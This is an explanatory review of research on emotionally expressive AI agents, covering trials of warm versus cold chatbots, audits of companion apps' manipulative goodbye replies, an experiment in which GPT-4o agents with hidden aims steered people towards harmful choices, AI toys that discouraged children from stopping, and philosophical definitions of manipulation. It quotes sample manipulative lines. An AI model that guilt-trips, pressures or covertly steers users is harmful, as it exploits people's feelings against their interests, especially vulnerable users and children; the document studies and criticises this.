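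The main results compare the two positive settings with the two negative ones, so they show the effect of a warm AI relative to a deliberately cold one. Everyone in the comparison used AI.

### A better mood and a fading attraction

People who discussed emotional matters rated their valence and arousal just before and just after each chat. After adjusting for how they felt beforehand, valence was 2.53 points higher on a 100-point scale after talking to a relationship-seeking AI than to a relationship-avoiding one. Because people were assigned to the AIs at random, this is good evidence that an agent's manner can change what people feel. The change was small, though, and the model had no emotion detector or target feeling, so the study did not test a customised affect transition.

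The lift in mood from relationship-seeking AI shrank by 0.12 points a session. With relationship-avoiding AI, mood after chats fell by a statistically insignificant 0.04 points a session. If both estimates are right, the gap between the two narrowed from about 3.3 points to 1.8 over 20 sessions. The benefit had faded by the end of the month but probably not disappeared.

The AI's appeal changed more. After the first session, people rated relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding AI, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Boredom with the relationship-seeking AI explains about half of this change, as its ratings fell by 0.17 points a session. Ratings of the relationship-avoiding AI rose by 0.19 points a session, so people were also coming to like a plainer manner that had put them off at first.

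Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between warm and cold AI (0.22 points) and stayed stable over time. Giving the model a memory of earlier chats did not make it more likeable, engaging or helpful. People noticed when the model had this memory, but even those whose model lacked it thought a relationship-seeking AI was more personalised. A friendly manner alone can apparently make an AI seem personalised.

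### Sadder to stop, but no healthier

Every Friday, people rated their attachment to the AI. The differences below are again between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding AI, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | What people rated | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | Sadness that the week's chats were over | +6.04 |
| Perceived understanding | Feeling connected to the AI and understood by it | +10.34 |
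| Reliance | Wanting its help between sessions, or acting on what it said | +2.71 |
| Self-disclosure | Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |

Separation distress rose in all groups over the month, by an average of 1.92 points a week, and it rose faster the more relationship-seeking the AI was. Perceived understanding fell by 1.70 points a week, and it fell faster with relationship-seeking AI. At the end, people who had talked to relationship-seeking AI also rated themselves 5.83 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future.

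The researchers also tested behaviour by telling people at the end of the study that the servers would shut down, then letting them either leave or spend extra time saying goodbye. (Some companion apps use the moment of goodbye to keep users talking.) In the month-long sample, 44 percent said goodbye. The odds were about half as high in the single-session sample, which implies a rate of roughly 28 percent. On average, people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to warm AI than to cold AI.

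None of this came with better health. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. Relationship-seeking made no significant difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95 percent interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow, so the lack of a detectable benefit is much stronger evidence than it would be in an experiment with 20 people. If a warmer manner improved emotional health over a month, the average improvement was probably tiny.

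Discussing their emotions every weekday left people with slightly worse emotional health at the end of the month than discussing policy did (−0.06 standard deviations), although those who discussed emotions had relied on the AI more.

### Why moderate warmth had the strongest effect

People found the AI most engaging, and became most attached to it, at a λ of 0.5. At +1 they liked it less and were less attached. Kirk and colleagues suggest that constant displays of emotion and claims of a personal history go beyond what people will accept from a machine. The trial tested only five settings, so the true peak may be somewhat above or below 0.5.

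The most effusive agent is therefore not necessarily the most influential. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model corresponded to a λ of about 0.28, more than halfway from the unsteered model to the setting that produced the most attachment.

### One extra person in 23

Averages can hide people who react badly, so Kirk and colleagues also drew two trend lines for each person, one for liking, based on daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was, and one for wanting, based on weekly ratings of separation distress. Both lines rose for 45.2 percent of people and fell for 18.1 percent. Another 13.8 percent came to like the AI more but want it less. The remaining 23.0 percent came to want it more but like it less, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of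 dependence.

To compare the groups, they used the number needed to harm, a figure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who would have to be exposed to something for one more of them to suffer a harm than would have done otherwise:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

The reported odds imply that about 25.4 percent of people with relationship-seeking (warm) AI showed wanting without liking, compared with 21.0 percent of those with relationship-avoiding (cold) AI. At those rates, about one more person in every 23 would show the pattern with a warm AI than with a cold one, so the number needed to harm is about 23. It was 11 when Kirk and colleagues compared people who discussed emotions with a warm AI with people who discussed policy with a cold one.

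"Harm" is a strong word here, because the main analysis counted any rise in one line combined with any fall in the other, even if someone became only very slightly sadder and very slightly less charmed. The result for relationship-seeking also comes from a one-sided test for increased risk, and its p-value of 0.025 would be about 0.05 in a two-sided test. Most people who showed the pattern with a warm AI would presumably have shown it with a cold one too.

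### What other trials found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and varied whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. Neither the type of chatbot nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

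People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every group. This is a correlation, and loneliness may have led them to use it more. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes research in which the influence seemed to run both ways, with lonelier people turning to chatbots and then becoming lonelier. On a broader measure of social connection, though, the research supported only the link from feeling less connected to using chatbots.

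In both the Oxford and MIT trials, a more engaging agent did not leave people healthier or less lonely after a month. Attachment rose with relationship-seeking AI in the Oxford trial, but not detectably with an engaging voice in the MIT trial. The Oxford researchers compared a much wider range of behaviour, from coldness to declarations of feeling, and had about twice as many people. They also asked about sadness at the end of a week's chats, which is milder than emotional dependence. An expressive voice may also matter less than what the agent says about itself.

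The choice of topic did affect one outcome in the MIT trial that Fang and colleagues had not included. Shi and colleagues analysed the 981 participants' preferences and found that daily chats shifted people's choice of confidant from other people towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. This fits the Oxford result that people who discussed emotions became more interested in AI companionship.

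*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans that kept the AI's tone the same and varied how much it agreed with people. Compared with a neutral AI, an agreeable one left people slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with others. People's general mood did not differ between the versions. Over the three weeks, people felt more understood by the agreeable and neutral AIs, the opposite of what happened in the Oxford trial.

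The most favourable result comes from *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a six-week trial in which some of 486 American students received a wellbeing app called Flourish. Compared with students on a waiting list, its users had more positive feelings, and the gap grew from week 4 (d = 0.23) to week 6 (d = 0.33). Their loneliness also fell faster, but depression and anxiety did not change significantly. The growing benefit suggests that people do not always tire of a friendly agent. However, Flourish also suggests activities such as paying someone a compliment, and these may explain much of the benefit. Students on a waiting list also know they are missing out, which could affect how they feel. Three of the six researchers work for the app's maker or hold shares in it.

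UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial in which 296 new students texted a fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a fellow student became less lonely. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, notes that the students in that group had briefly met face to face first, which may have helped.

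Taking AI away is another way to measure its effect. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (0.10 standard deviations) and saw more people in person, but their mood and broader wellbeing did not change. Most of them had used AI mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had started asking friends and colleagues for help instead. If using any AI displaces a little human contact, a comparison of warm and cold AI would not show it, because both groups would lose the same amount. The result is less secure than a blind trial's because people knew they were abstaining. Dropout was also uneven, at 26 percent in the one-day group and 14 percent in the two-week group.

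### Is this dependence?

Kirk and colleagues take the distinction between liking and wanting from research on addiction, in which people can keep seeking something they enjoy less and less. They describe their findings as early signals. For the general population, they think displacement may be a better description than dependence. Displacement means that people spend time on something that does them no good, which leaves less time for things that would.

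Some of the evidence has more ordinary explanations. Novelty fades in most activities, and few people would find a compulsory daily chat as interesting on day 20 as on day 1. Kirk and colleagues accept that excitement also fades in good human relationships while attachment grows, but they were worried that participants came to feel less understood. Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants came to feel more understood, so the decline may depend on the model or on how the researchers asked about it.

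The measure of wanting is also weak, because it relied on agreement with one sentence, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The rise over the month came mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose access, and someone might feel the same sadness at the end of an evening class.

Addiction involves more than that. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) lists the usual features of problematic technology use, including distress when it is unavailable, needing more of it for the same satisfaction, losing control over the time spent, and neglecting work or other people. The Oxford trial could hardly have detected a loss of control, because it paid people to have a fixed number of short chats. As for needing more, people liked the strongest version less than the moderate one.

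Suh and colleagues followed up 114 people from a five-week experiment in which assigned social and emotional chats had increased attachment to AI but not self-reported dependence. A year later, people who had been more strongly motivated to use AI reported more problematic use, especially if they used it to manage their feelings. But the questionnaire on problematic use includes questions about turning to AI to relieve anxiety, so it partly overlaps with the measure of using AI to manage feelings. The researchers also hadn't measured problematic use earlier, so some of these people may have had the problem from the start.

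Kirk and colleagues also did not randomly assign people to a month of daily chats or a single session, and people willing to sign up for the month may differ from people who agree to one session. The month-long group reported their interest in AI companionship just after their last chats, while the single-session group reported theirs after a month without any. These problems weaken any claim that a month of AI did something that one session did not, including the comparisons of goodbyes and of future interest. They do not affect the comparisons between warm and cold AI, because people were randomly assigned to one or the other within each sample.

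However, the trial may understate the risk to some people. It used a general sample, few of whom would have chosen to talk to a companion every day. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with few social ties who seek emotional support from AI companions. The average effect could be zero even if such a group was harmed, as long as others benefited or the group was small.

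Studies of committed users can't establish what chatbot use does to people, because the users chose their own habits. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who stayed more engaged with their chatbots had lower wellbeing, and spending less time with people in person statistically accounted for most of the link. But the same follow-up survey measured current chatbot use, time with people and final wellbeing, so unhappy people might have withdrawn from others first and turned to chatbots afterwards.

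The controlled trials are also too short to show what happens over years. The longest one discussed here, a trial of the Flourish app, lasted six weeks. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials that found short-term improvements in depression and anxiety symptoms but no significant long-term ones. Most of those trials followed people for eight weeks or less.

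### What carries over to games and tutors

The safest lesson for makers of games and tutors is to test characters over more than one session. In the Oxford trial, first-session results overestimated the lasting appeal of a friendly manner and underestimated that of a plain one. A studio or school that chose between two characters after one session could therefore pick the one with less lasting appeal. The same problem affects training that rewards a model for a simulated user's mood at the end of one conversation. Developers should also test intermediate levels of expression, though a λ of 0.5 has no equivalent in a cartoon companion's face or voice.

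The health results matter less for a game. Players don't expect a horror game to reduce their anxiety, and a player who is sad when a story ends may have had the experience the author intended. The findings on attachment matter more for a game with no ending and a character who asks the player to come back, because the player's sadness at leaving can benefit the publisher even if the player is no longer having fun.

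People in the trial did not find a warm AI more useful than a cold one, even when they enjoyed it more, which suggests that warmth may not make a tutor more helpful either. But they were judging conversations about their lives or about policy, and none of them took a test. The trial can't show whether a warm tutor would keep a pupil practising for longer, or whether the pupil would stop asking the teacher for help. All the participants were adults, so the results may not hold for children.

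The Oxford model also did not adapt its warmth to the user's feelings. Pupils might tire more slowly of an agent that became friendlier only when they were struggling than of one that was friendly all the time. But the adaptive agent might also teach them that struggling is the way to get attention. To find out, researchers would need to run both versions for a whole term and measure learning and requests for human help as well as mood.

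## Are users' feelings already being exploited, and does it work?

Most companion apps make money from subscriptions, paid extras or advertising, so the companies gain when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) recorded how popular apps reply when a user says goodbye, then tested whether such replies keep people talking.

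### Saying goodbye to six apps

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app. De Freitas and colleagues searched real conversations for 60 farewell phrases, including "gtg" and "ttyl". These appeared in 23 percent of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 12 percent of those with Flourish, the wellbeing app from the six-week student trial. Longer conversations were more likely to include a farewell.

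For the audit, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user, exchanging four messages with a companion and then sending a stock goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 1,200 replies, 200 from each of six apps, and two of the researchers sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Some replies used more than one tactic, so the shares below add up to more than 100 percent.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
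|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Emotional pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "By the way I took a selfie today...Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 13% |
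| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as though the user had not said it | 3% |

PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59 percent of its replies, Talkie in 57 percent, Replika in 31 percent, Character.ai in 26.5 percent, Chai in 13.5 percent and Flourish in none. The paper's overall rate of 37 percent excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the rate to 31 percent. Some press coverage, such as Madhyamam's *AI companion apps use emotional manipulation to keep users engaged*, gives an earlier figure of 43 percent. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette (*‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, 2025) that the rate was much higher than anyone on the team had expected.

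Only the apps' replies were real, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells". GPT-4o had instructions to be engaging and ask follow-up questions, and a person who wrote less or had used the app for months might get different replies. The rate is also a share of goodbyes, not of conversations. If 12 to 23 percent of conversations include a goodbye and 37 percent of goodbyes get a manipulative reply, roughly 4 to 9 percent of conversations would include such a reply. This estimate is rough because the two sets of figures come from mostly different apps.

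### Did anyone design this?

The audit can't show why the apps replied as they did. De Freitas and colleagues write that some platforms "actively exploit" farewells, which suggests intent, but they leave open whether the behaviour comes from developers' instructions, model optimisation or a side effect of training. They also ask whether designers know how common it is.

Some of these tactics may come from the characters. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and Character.ai advertises that users create its characters. If a user has written a jealous vampire, a jealous goodbye fits the character, and a line about grabbing someone's arm reads like ordinary role-play. This explanation fits Replika less well, because it offers a single supportive companion and still used the tactics in almost a third of its replies.

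The companies' incentives don't settle the matter either. Flourish had no paid extras at the time and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a declared social purpose. De Freitas and colleagues take its clean record as support for the idea that a designer's aims affect how an app behaves. It shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressuring them to stay. But Flourish is only one app, and it differs from the others in many ways. Among the other five, only PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements. PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates of the five, and Chai had the lowest.

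### "Before you go"

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a GPT-4 companion. Each person then said goodbye, and Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative lines. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Extra time | Extra messages | Effect on messages (d) |
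|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 | |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| Premature exit | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 0.67 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 0.61 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 1.31 |

Every line kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The paper's best-known figure, up to 14 times more engagement, refers to the messages people sent after the fear-of-missing-out line, and it is so large partly because people sent almost none after a neutral goodbye. The same line kept people about 80 seconds longer. That line, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", also invited an answer more than the others did, and a polite person would probably ask what the thing was.

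Another experiment, with 1,160 people, compared that line with a neutral goodbye after 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The line worked equally well after both lengths of chat, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on a bond with the companion.

In the second experiment, curiosity averaged 68 out of 100 after the fear-of-missing-out line and about 51 after a neutral goodbye (d of 0.51 after long chats and 0.60 after short ones). Both groups rated how enjoyable it would be to continue at about 57, so people did not stay because they were having fun. Because the researchers assigned the lines at random, the difference in curiosity is good evidence that one sentence changed what people felt. The line was the same for everyone who saw it, though, so it was not a customised affect transition.

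The evidence on anger is weaker. In the first experiment, people who felt angrier after a manipulative line sent more messages and wrote more words but did not stay longer, which would fit a quick, angry reply. But they rated their feelings after they had finished chatting, so the extra messages may have caused some of the anger. Guilt did not explain any of the effects, perhaps because people felt little guilt about leaving a chatbot they had first used 15 minutes earlier.

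The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative line. Three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43 percent were courteous about it. One told Jessie, "You have been more than enough." Another responded to the claim that Jessie existed only for them by saying Jessie was "going to stop existing lol". The courtesy fits the idea that people apply the same social rules to machines as to each other, and it gives a chatbot another chance to restart the conversation.

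These participants had no history with Jessie and said goodbye because the researchers told them to. The effect could be larger for someone who has confided in a companion for a year, or smaller for someone who needs to leave. The researchers also did not follow participants afterwards. An extra minute of chat matters little to most people, but De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether repeated exposure harms users, particularly teenagers and those who rely on a companion for emotional support.

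### What it costs the company

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with an app from a fictional company and rated their reactions from 0 to 100. Their intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral goodbye, compared with 74 after the restraint line, 70 after emotional neglect and 60 after pressure to respond. People also said they would be more likely to warn others about the app. The restraint and neglect lines made them more inclined to think the company deserved to be sued.

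The fear-of-missing-out line had no significant effect on any of these ratings, although people found it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The most effective tactic was therefore also among the least harmful to the company. If these intentions carry over to real customers, market pressure would discourage companies from using begging or grabbing, but would do little to discourage the fear-of-missing-out line.

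Recognising manipulation may help users resist it. In a later talk, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) adds that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity.

Some people reacted more strongly than the averages suggest. After the Jessie experiment, participants on Reddit described the chatbot as "clingy" and "possessive". One wrote that it reminded them of a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide if they broke up. A line that mildly irritates most people could be much worse for someone with that history.

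### Steering a decision

An agent with a hidden aim might do more damage by changing what people choose. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to financial or emotional decisions and to one of three agents, all running on GPT-4o. In the financial decisions, people chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. The emotional decisions were about low self-esteem, a quarrel with a close friend and criticism at work.

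Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. For the quarrel, the good option was to deal with the problem actively, and the harmful ones were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself. People rated the options, talked to the agent for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

The neutral agent had instructions to help. The manipulative agent secretly scored 100 points for steering the person to one harmful option, 50 for another and nothing for the good one. A third agent had the same hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt-tripping and false urgency. The table shows how often people changed their preferred option.

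| Change of preference | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial, to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional, to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional, to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The hidden aim made a large difference. For both kinds of decision, its effect on harmful changes was about 0.68 on Cohen's h, the counterpart of d for comparing percentages. (For harmful changes in financial decisions, the paper's abstract gives 35.8 percent with the neutral agent and 62.3 percent with the hidden aim, but the reported effect size fits the figures in the table.)

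Most people who talked to a manipulative agent did not seem to realise it was manipulating them, and between 76 and 87 percent found it helpful. An agent can evidently please people while steering them towards something bad for them, so satisfaction ratings would be a poor safeguard.

Giving the agent the list of tactics did not significantly change people's choices. It may have made the agent's hidden motive easier to notice, since 29 percent of people making financial decisions mentioned signs of one when the agent had the list, compared with 13 percent when it had only the aim. Few people making emotional decisions mentioned such signs with any of the agents.

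It isn't clear how much of this influence worked through feelings. The agent with the list often tried to make people feel good, especially about emotional decisions, but it could also misdescribe a product. Sabour and colleagues measured people's preferences but not their moods. All three agents also knew the person's personality scores, so we can't tell from the experiment whether tailoring the approach to the individual helped.

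The difference between the agents' results probably overstates the effect of manipulation alone, because the neutral agent was pushing people towards good options. The problems were also imaginary, and people may protect their own savings or friendships more carefully than a stranger's. But the researchers excluded people with mental or physical health conditions, some of whom might have been easier to influence.

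### Sadder, but hardly more generous

In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) varied the agent's manner but kept its aim the same. They had 360 people from Britain and the European Union talk for three minutes to one of eight GPT-4o chatbots that asked for donations to a fictional wildlife charity. The chatbots were optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The pessimistic ones were instructed never to mention hope and to focus on loss and death. People then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give.

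Pessimistic chatbots clearly made people feel worse than optimistic ones did. Valence, a measure of how positive people felt, was 1.85 points lower, and they felt less in control. They also trusted the pessimistic chatbots slightly less and thought them less competent.

Donations did not differ significantly across the eight chatbots (p = 0.07). People gave slightly more to the pessimistic ones, but this difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05) and explained only about 1 percent of the variation. Neither authority nor emotional reasoning had a significant effect. The authority result is less informative because, in a separate check, only 59 percent of people recognised whether a chatbot was meant to be authoritative or submissive.

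Genç and colleagues warn that pessimistic language can put people in a bad mood and so make them more compliant. But in their own data, people who felt better after the chat gave more, about €0.52 for each point of valence, so a chatbot that lowered their mood should have raised less money. If pessimism did increase donations, it may have been because it made the animals' situation seem more urgent.

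The two experiments conflict less than they appear to, because they changed different things. Sabour and colleagues changed the agent's goal and saw a large effect, but adding emotional tactics to the same goal did not increase it. Genç and colleagues changed only the agent's manner, which affected mood but had very little effect on behaviour. An agent's hidden goal may therefore be more dangerous than its emotional style. Neither experiment lasted long enough to test what a trusted companion could do after months of conversation.

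### Toys that don't want to be put away

Companies sell AI toys to young children as both playmates and teachers. Most contain a chatbot much like those adults use. Some toys have discouraged people from stopping play.

In 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested four toys, and two of them at times discouraged the testers from leaving, according to the summary of its report on FlowingData (2025). The four toys were Curio's Grok (a soft toy, not the chatbot), FoloToy's Kumma, Miko 3 and Robot MINI (Data Privacy and Security Insider).

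Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) describes tests of Grem, Bondu and Miko 3. When a tester with an account for a six-year-old ignored Bondu, it sent several messages to restart the conversation. It told a tester who worried about using it too much, "I'm real as your friend". When a tester asked Miko 3 whether it liked their talks as much as the tester did, it replied, "Not as much as I like you."

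Common Sense Media concludes that the companies deliberately design toys to create emotional bonds, citing features such as remembering past conversations and using the child's name. It also notes that some toys limit free use, such as to 30 hours a month, so a child's attachment can become a reason to pay. The companies' marketing is better evidence of intent than anything in the audit of companion apps. NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season* reports that Miko advertises "Artificial Intelligence. Genuine friendship." But a Miko executive said that its robot encourages children to spend time with friends and family, and that the company doesn't aim to have them feel attached only to the device. A company can also want a child to like a toy without wanting the child to feel bad about putting it down.

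The testers in the Common Sense assessment were adults. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a study in which researchers filmed 14 children playing with Gabbo, another Curio toy, at London children's centres. Some hugged and kissed it and said they loved it, though the researchers say this may just have been imaginative play.

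Gabbo responded poorly to feelings. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", it misheard, told the child not to worry because it was "a happy little bot", and suggested they keep the fun going. When a five-year-old said "I love you", it answered with a reminder to follow "the guidelines provided". The first reply probably came from a faulty microphone or speech recogniser and the second from a clumsy safety filter, so both look like the result of poor engineering rather than exploitation. They could still matter, because a child who confides in a toy may not tell an adult.

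Children don't always grow attached to these toys. UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of eight children who played with AI toys on campus. They began by asking the toys introductory questions but quickly became frustrated and then "outright hostile" (Schlosser, *Kids go from curious to frustrated playing with AI-stuffed toys*, 2026). Several of the Cambridge children were also visibly frustrated when Gabbo did not seem to listen. A toy that listened better might avoid this and hold a child's affection for longer.

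PIRG's next round of tests, in 2026, covered seven toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects. Their safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on. If other toys have the same weakness, a toy that keeps a child talking is more likely to give unsafe answers, even if the child never becomes attached to it.

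The tests show that particular toys gave such replies, mostly to adults who were looking for problems, but they can't show how often children hear them at home. Common Sense Media judged 27 percent of the replies in its tests unsuitable for children, while only 4 percent of parents whose children use AI toys reported that a toy had said something inappropriate. The testers deliberately raised risky subjects, and parents miss much of what a toy says, so the true rate could be far from either figure.

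There is even less evidence on whether the toys help or harm children in the long run. Most parents and educators in the Cambridge study thought AI toys could help children learn to communicate, but others feared that children would come to prefer a friend who always agrees. To test either idea, researchers would need to give the toys to some families and not others, then measure the children's language and friendships months later.

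## Where does emotional design become manipulation?

A film composer can frighten an audience with a few notes, a good friend can talk someone out of a bad mood, and teachers make pupils feel proud or ashamed every day. Few people object to all of this, so an agent does nothing wrong merely by changing how someone feels. But an agent, like a friend but unlike a film, can fit its influence to one person, and it may do so for a company that profits from the result. To decide when such influence becomes manipulation, some philosophers look at whether the person can see it, some at what guides the influencer's choice of method, and some at whether it leaves the person worse off.

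### Three definitions

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. An influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it, or if it defeats assumptions that people can normally rely on. In the paper's example, graphic health warnings on cigarette packets aren't manipulative because smokers can guess why the pictures are there, even if they don't know the psychology behind them. The warnings would be manipulative if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid officials to introduce them so that smokers would take up drinking.

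In a shorter article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) add that online manipulation targets and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. In their longer article, the only strictly necessary condition for manipulation is that the influence is hidden. It works by exploiting a weakness, and targeting it at one person makes it more effective and so more worrying.

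Guilt trips are hard for this account to explain. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, retells an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which a father doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. He keeps telling her how sick with fear her parents will be, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. She may know what he is doing, yet most people would say he manipulated her. Susser and colleagues reply that he coerced her if she couldn't resist, and that otherwise she just acted on a bad reason. Neither description seems quite right. Klenk also objects that if manipulation ends when the victim notices it, preventing it becomes partly the victim's job. Governments might then teach people to spot tricks when they should be stopping companies from using them.

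Klenk's own account looks at why the influencer chose a particular method. M tries to manipulate S if

- M aims for S to do, think or feel something by using a certain method, and
- M disregards whether that method reveals to S any reasons there are for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, gives the example of a politician who uses sound arguments only because they win votes. The politician counts as a manipulator because he or she would have lied if a lie had won more. Klenk originally called such influence careless but now prefers "indifferent", since manipulators often plan with great care. The account can also cover machines that have no intentions. For example, a video recommender's function is to keep people watching, and it selects whatever does that, whether or not the viewer has a reason to watch.

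The problem with this definition is its breadth. A film composer who chooses shrieking violins because they frighten people counts as a manipulator, since the violins don't reveal any reason to be afraid. So do parents who use whatever works to get a small child into a coat, because the child can't yet follow the reasons. Klenk accepts the point about parents and suspects that such manipulation is often permissible. But then we can no longer conclude that something is wrong just because it is manipulation. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) also raises the worry that every system that generates text might turn out to be manipulative.

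The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes Barnhill's definition of manipulation as directly influencing someone so that her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals, in ways that are typically or probably against her self-interest. For instance, an ideal belief is true, and an ideal emotion suits the situation. Harm alone is therefore not enough, so an honest argument that led someone to make a bad investment would not be manipulation.

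Manipulation is harder to judge when it is meant to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back, and a friend who uses a manipulative tactic to keep her away. The friend serves her interests and may be justified, but an open way of helping would still have been better. Barnhill's definition could still cover this case because it includes the word "typically", and the same tactic might harm most people. But that would mean condemning the friend's tactic for its usual effect on others, even though it helped this woman.

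### Four agents

None of these philosophers discussed the four agents in the table, so it gives what their definitions seem to imply.

| Agent | Hidden influence? | Indifferent to reasons? | Against the person's interests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horror game that reads fear | Only if the player doesn't know it senses her fear | Yes, taken literally | No, if she enjoys the fright |
| Tutor that lets a pupil stay confused | No, if he can guess why it withholds the answer | No, if it wants him to see the reasons for himself | No, if he works it out |
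| Tutor that acts disappointed | The display is open, but the reason for choosing it may not be | Yes, if any display that produced more work would do | Unclear, since he may learn more but feel undeserved guilt |
| Companion that acts hurt at goodbye | No, if the user sees that it is trying to keep him | Yes, if the display is there to keep him | Depends on what staying costs him |

An openly advertised horror game is manipulative only under the indifference account, and that need not be a criticism of the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that playing on emotions in drama, or tricking an opponent in a game, may not be wrong, because the usual presumption against manipulation doesn't apply. The hidden-influence account is about decisions, so it applies better to a game that secretly detects when a player is most frightened and offers to sell her a better weapon at that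 moment.

The case of the confused pupil is the least disputed. Working through confusion can help people learn, so a tutor might withhold an answer to help the pupil understand. But a company might leave pupils confused because confused pupils stay on its website longer. The pupil would see the same screen, but on Klenk's account the tutor would be manipulative.

The accounts differ most on the disappointed tutor. Klenk discusses a similar case, in which a health assistant looks through a user's recent purchases and says the user should be ashamed of ordering a certain meal. Suppose a pupil rushes through five problems and the tutor sighs. If the sigh draws his attention to careless work, it points to a reason for trying again. But the tutor may have learned only that sighing gets another ten minutes of work out of this child. If his marks improve, the self-interest account gives little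 reason to object, even though he is working to spare a program's feelings. The hidden-influence account could give one, because users of a customised agent can see its display without knowing why it was chosen. The pupil hears the sigh but doesn't know that his dislike of letting people down is why the tutor chose it.

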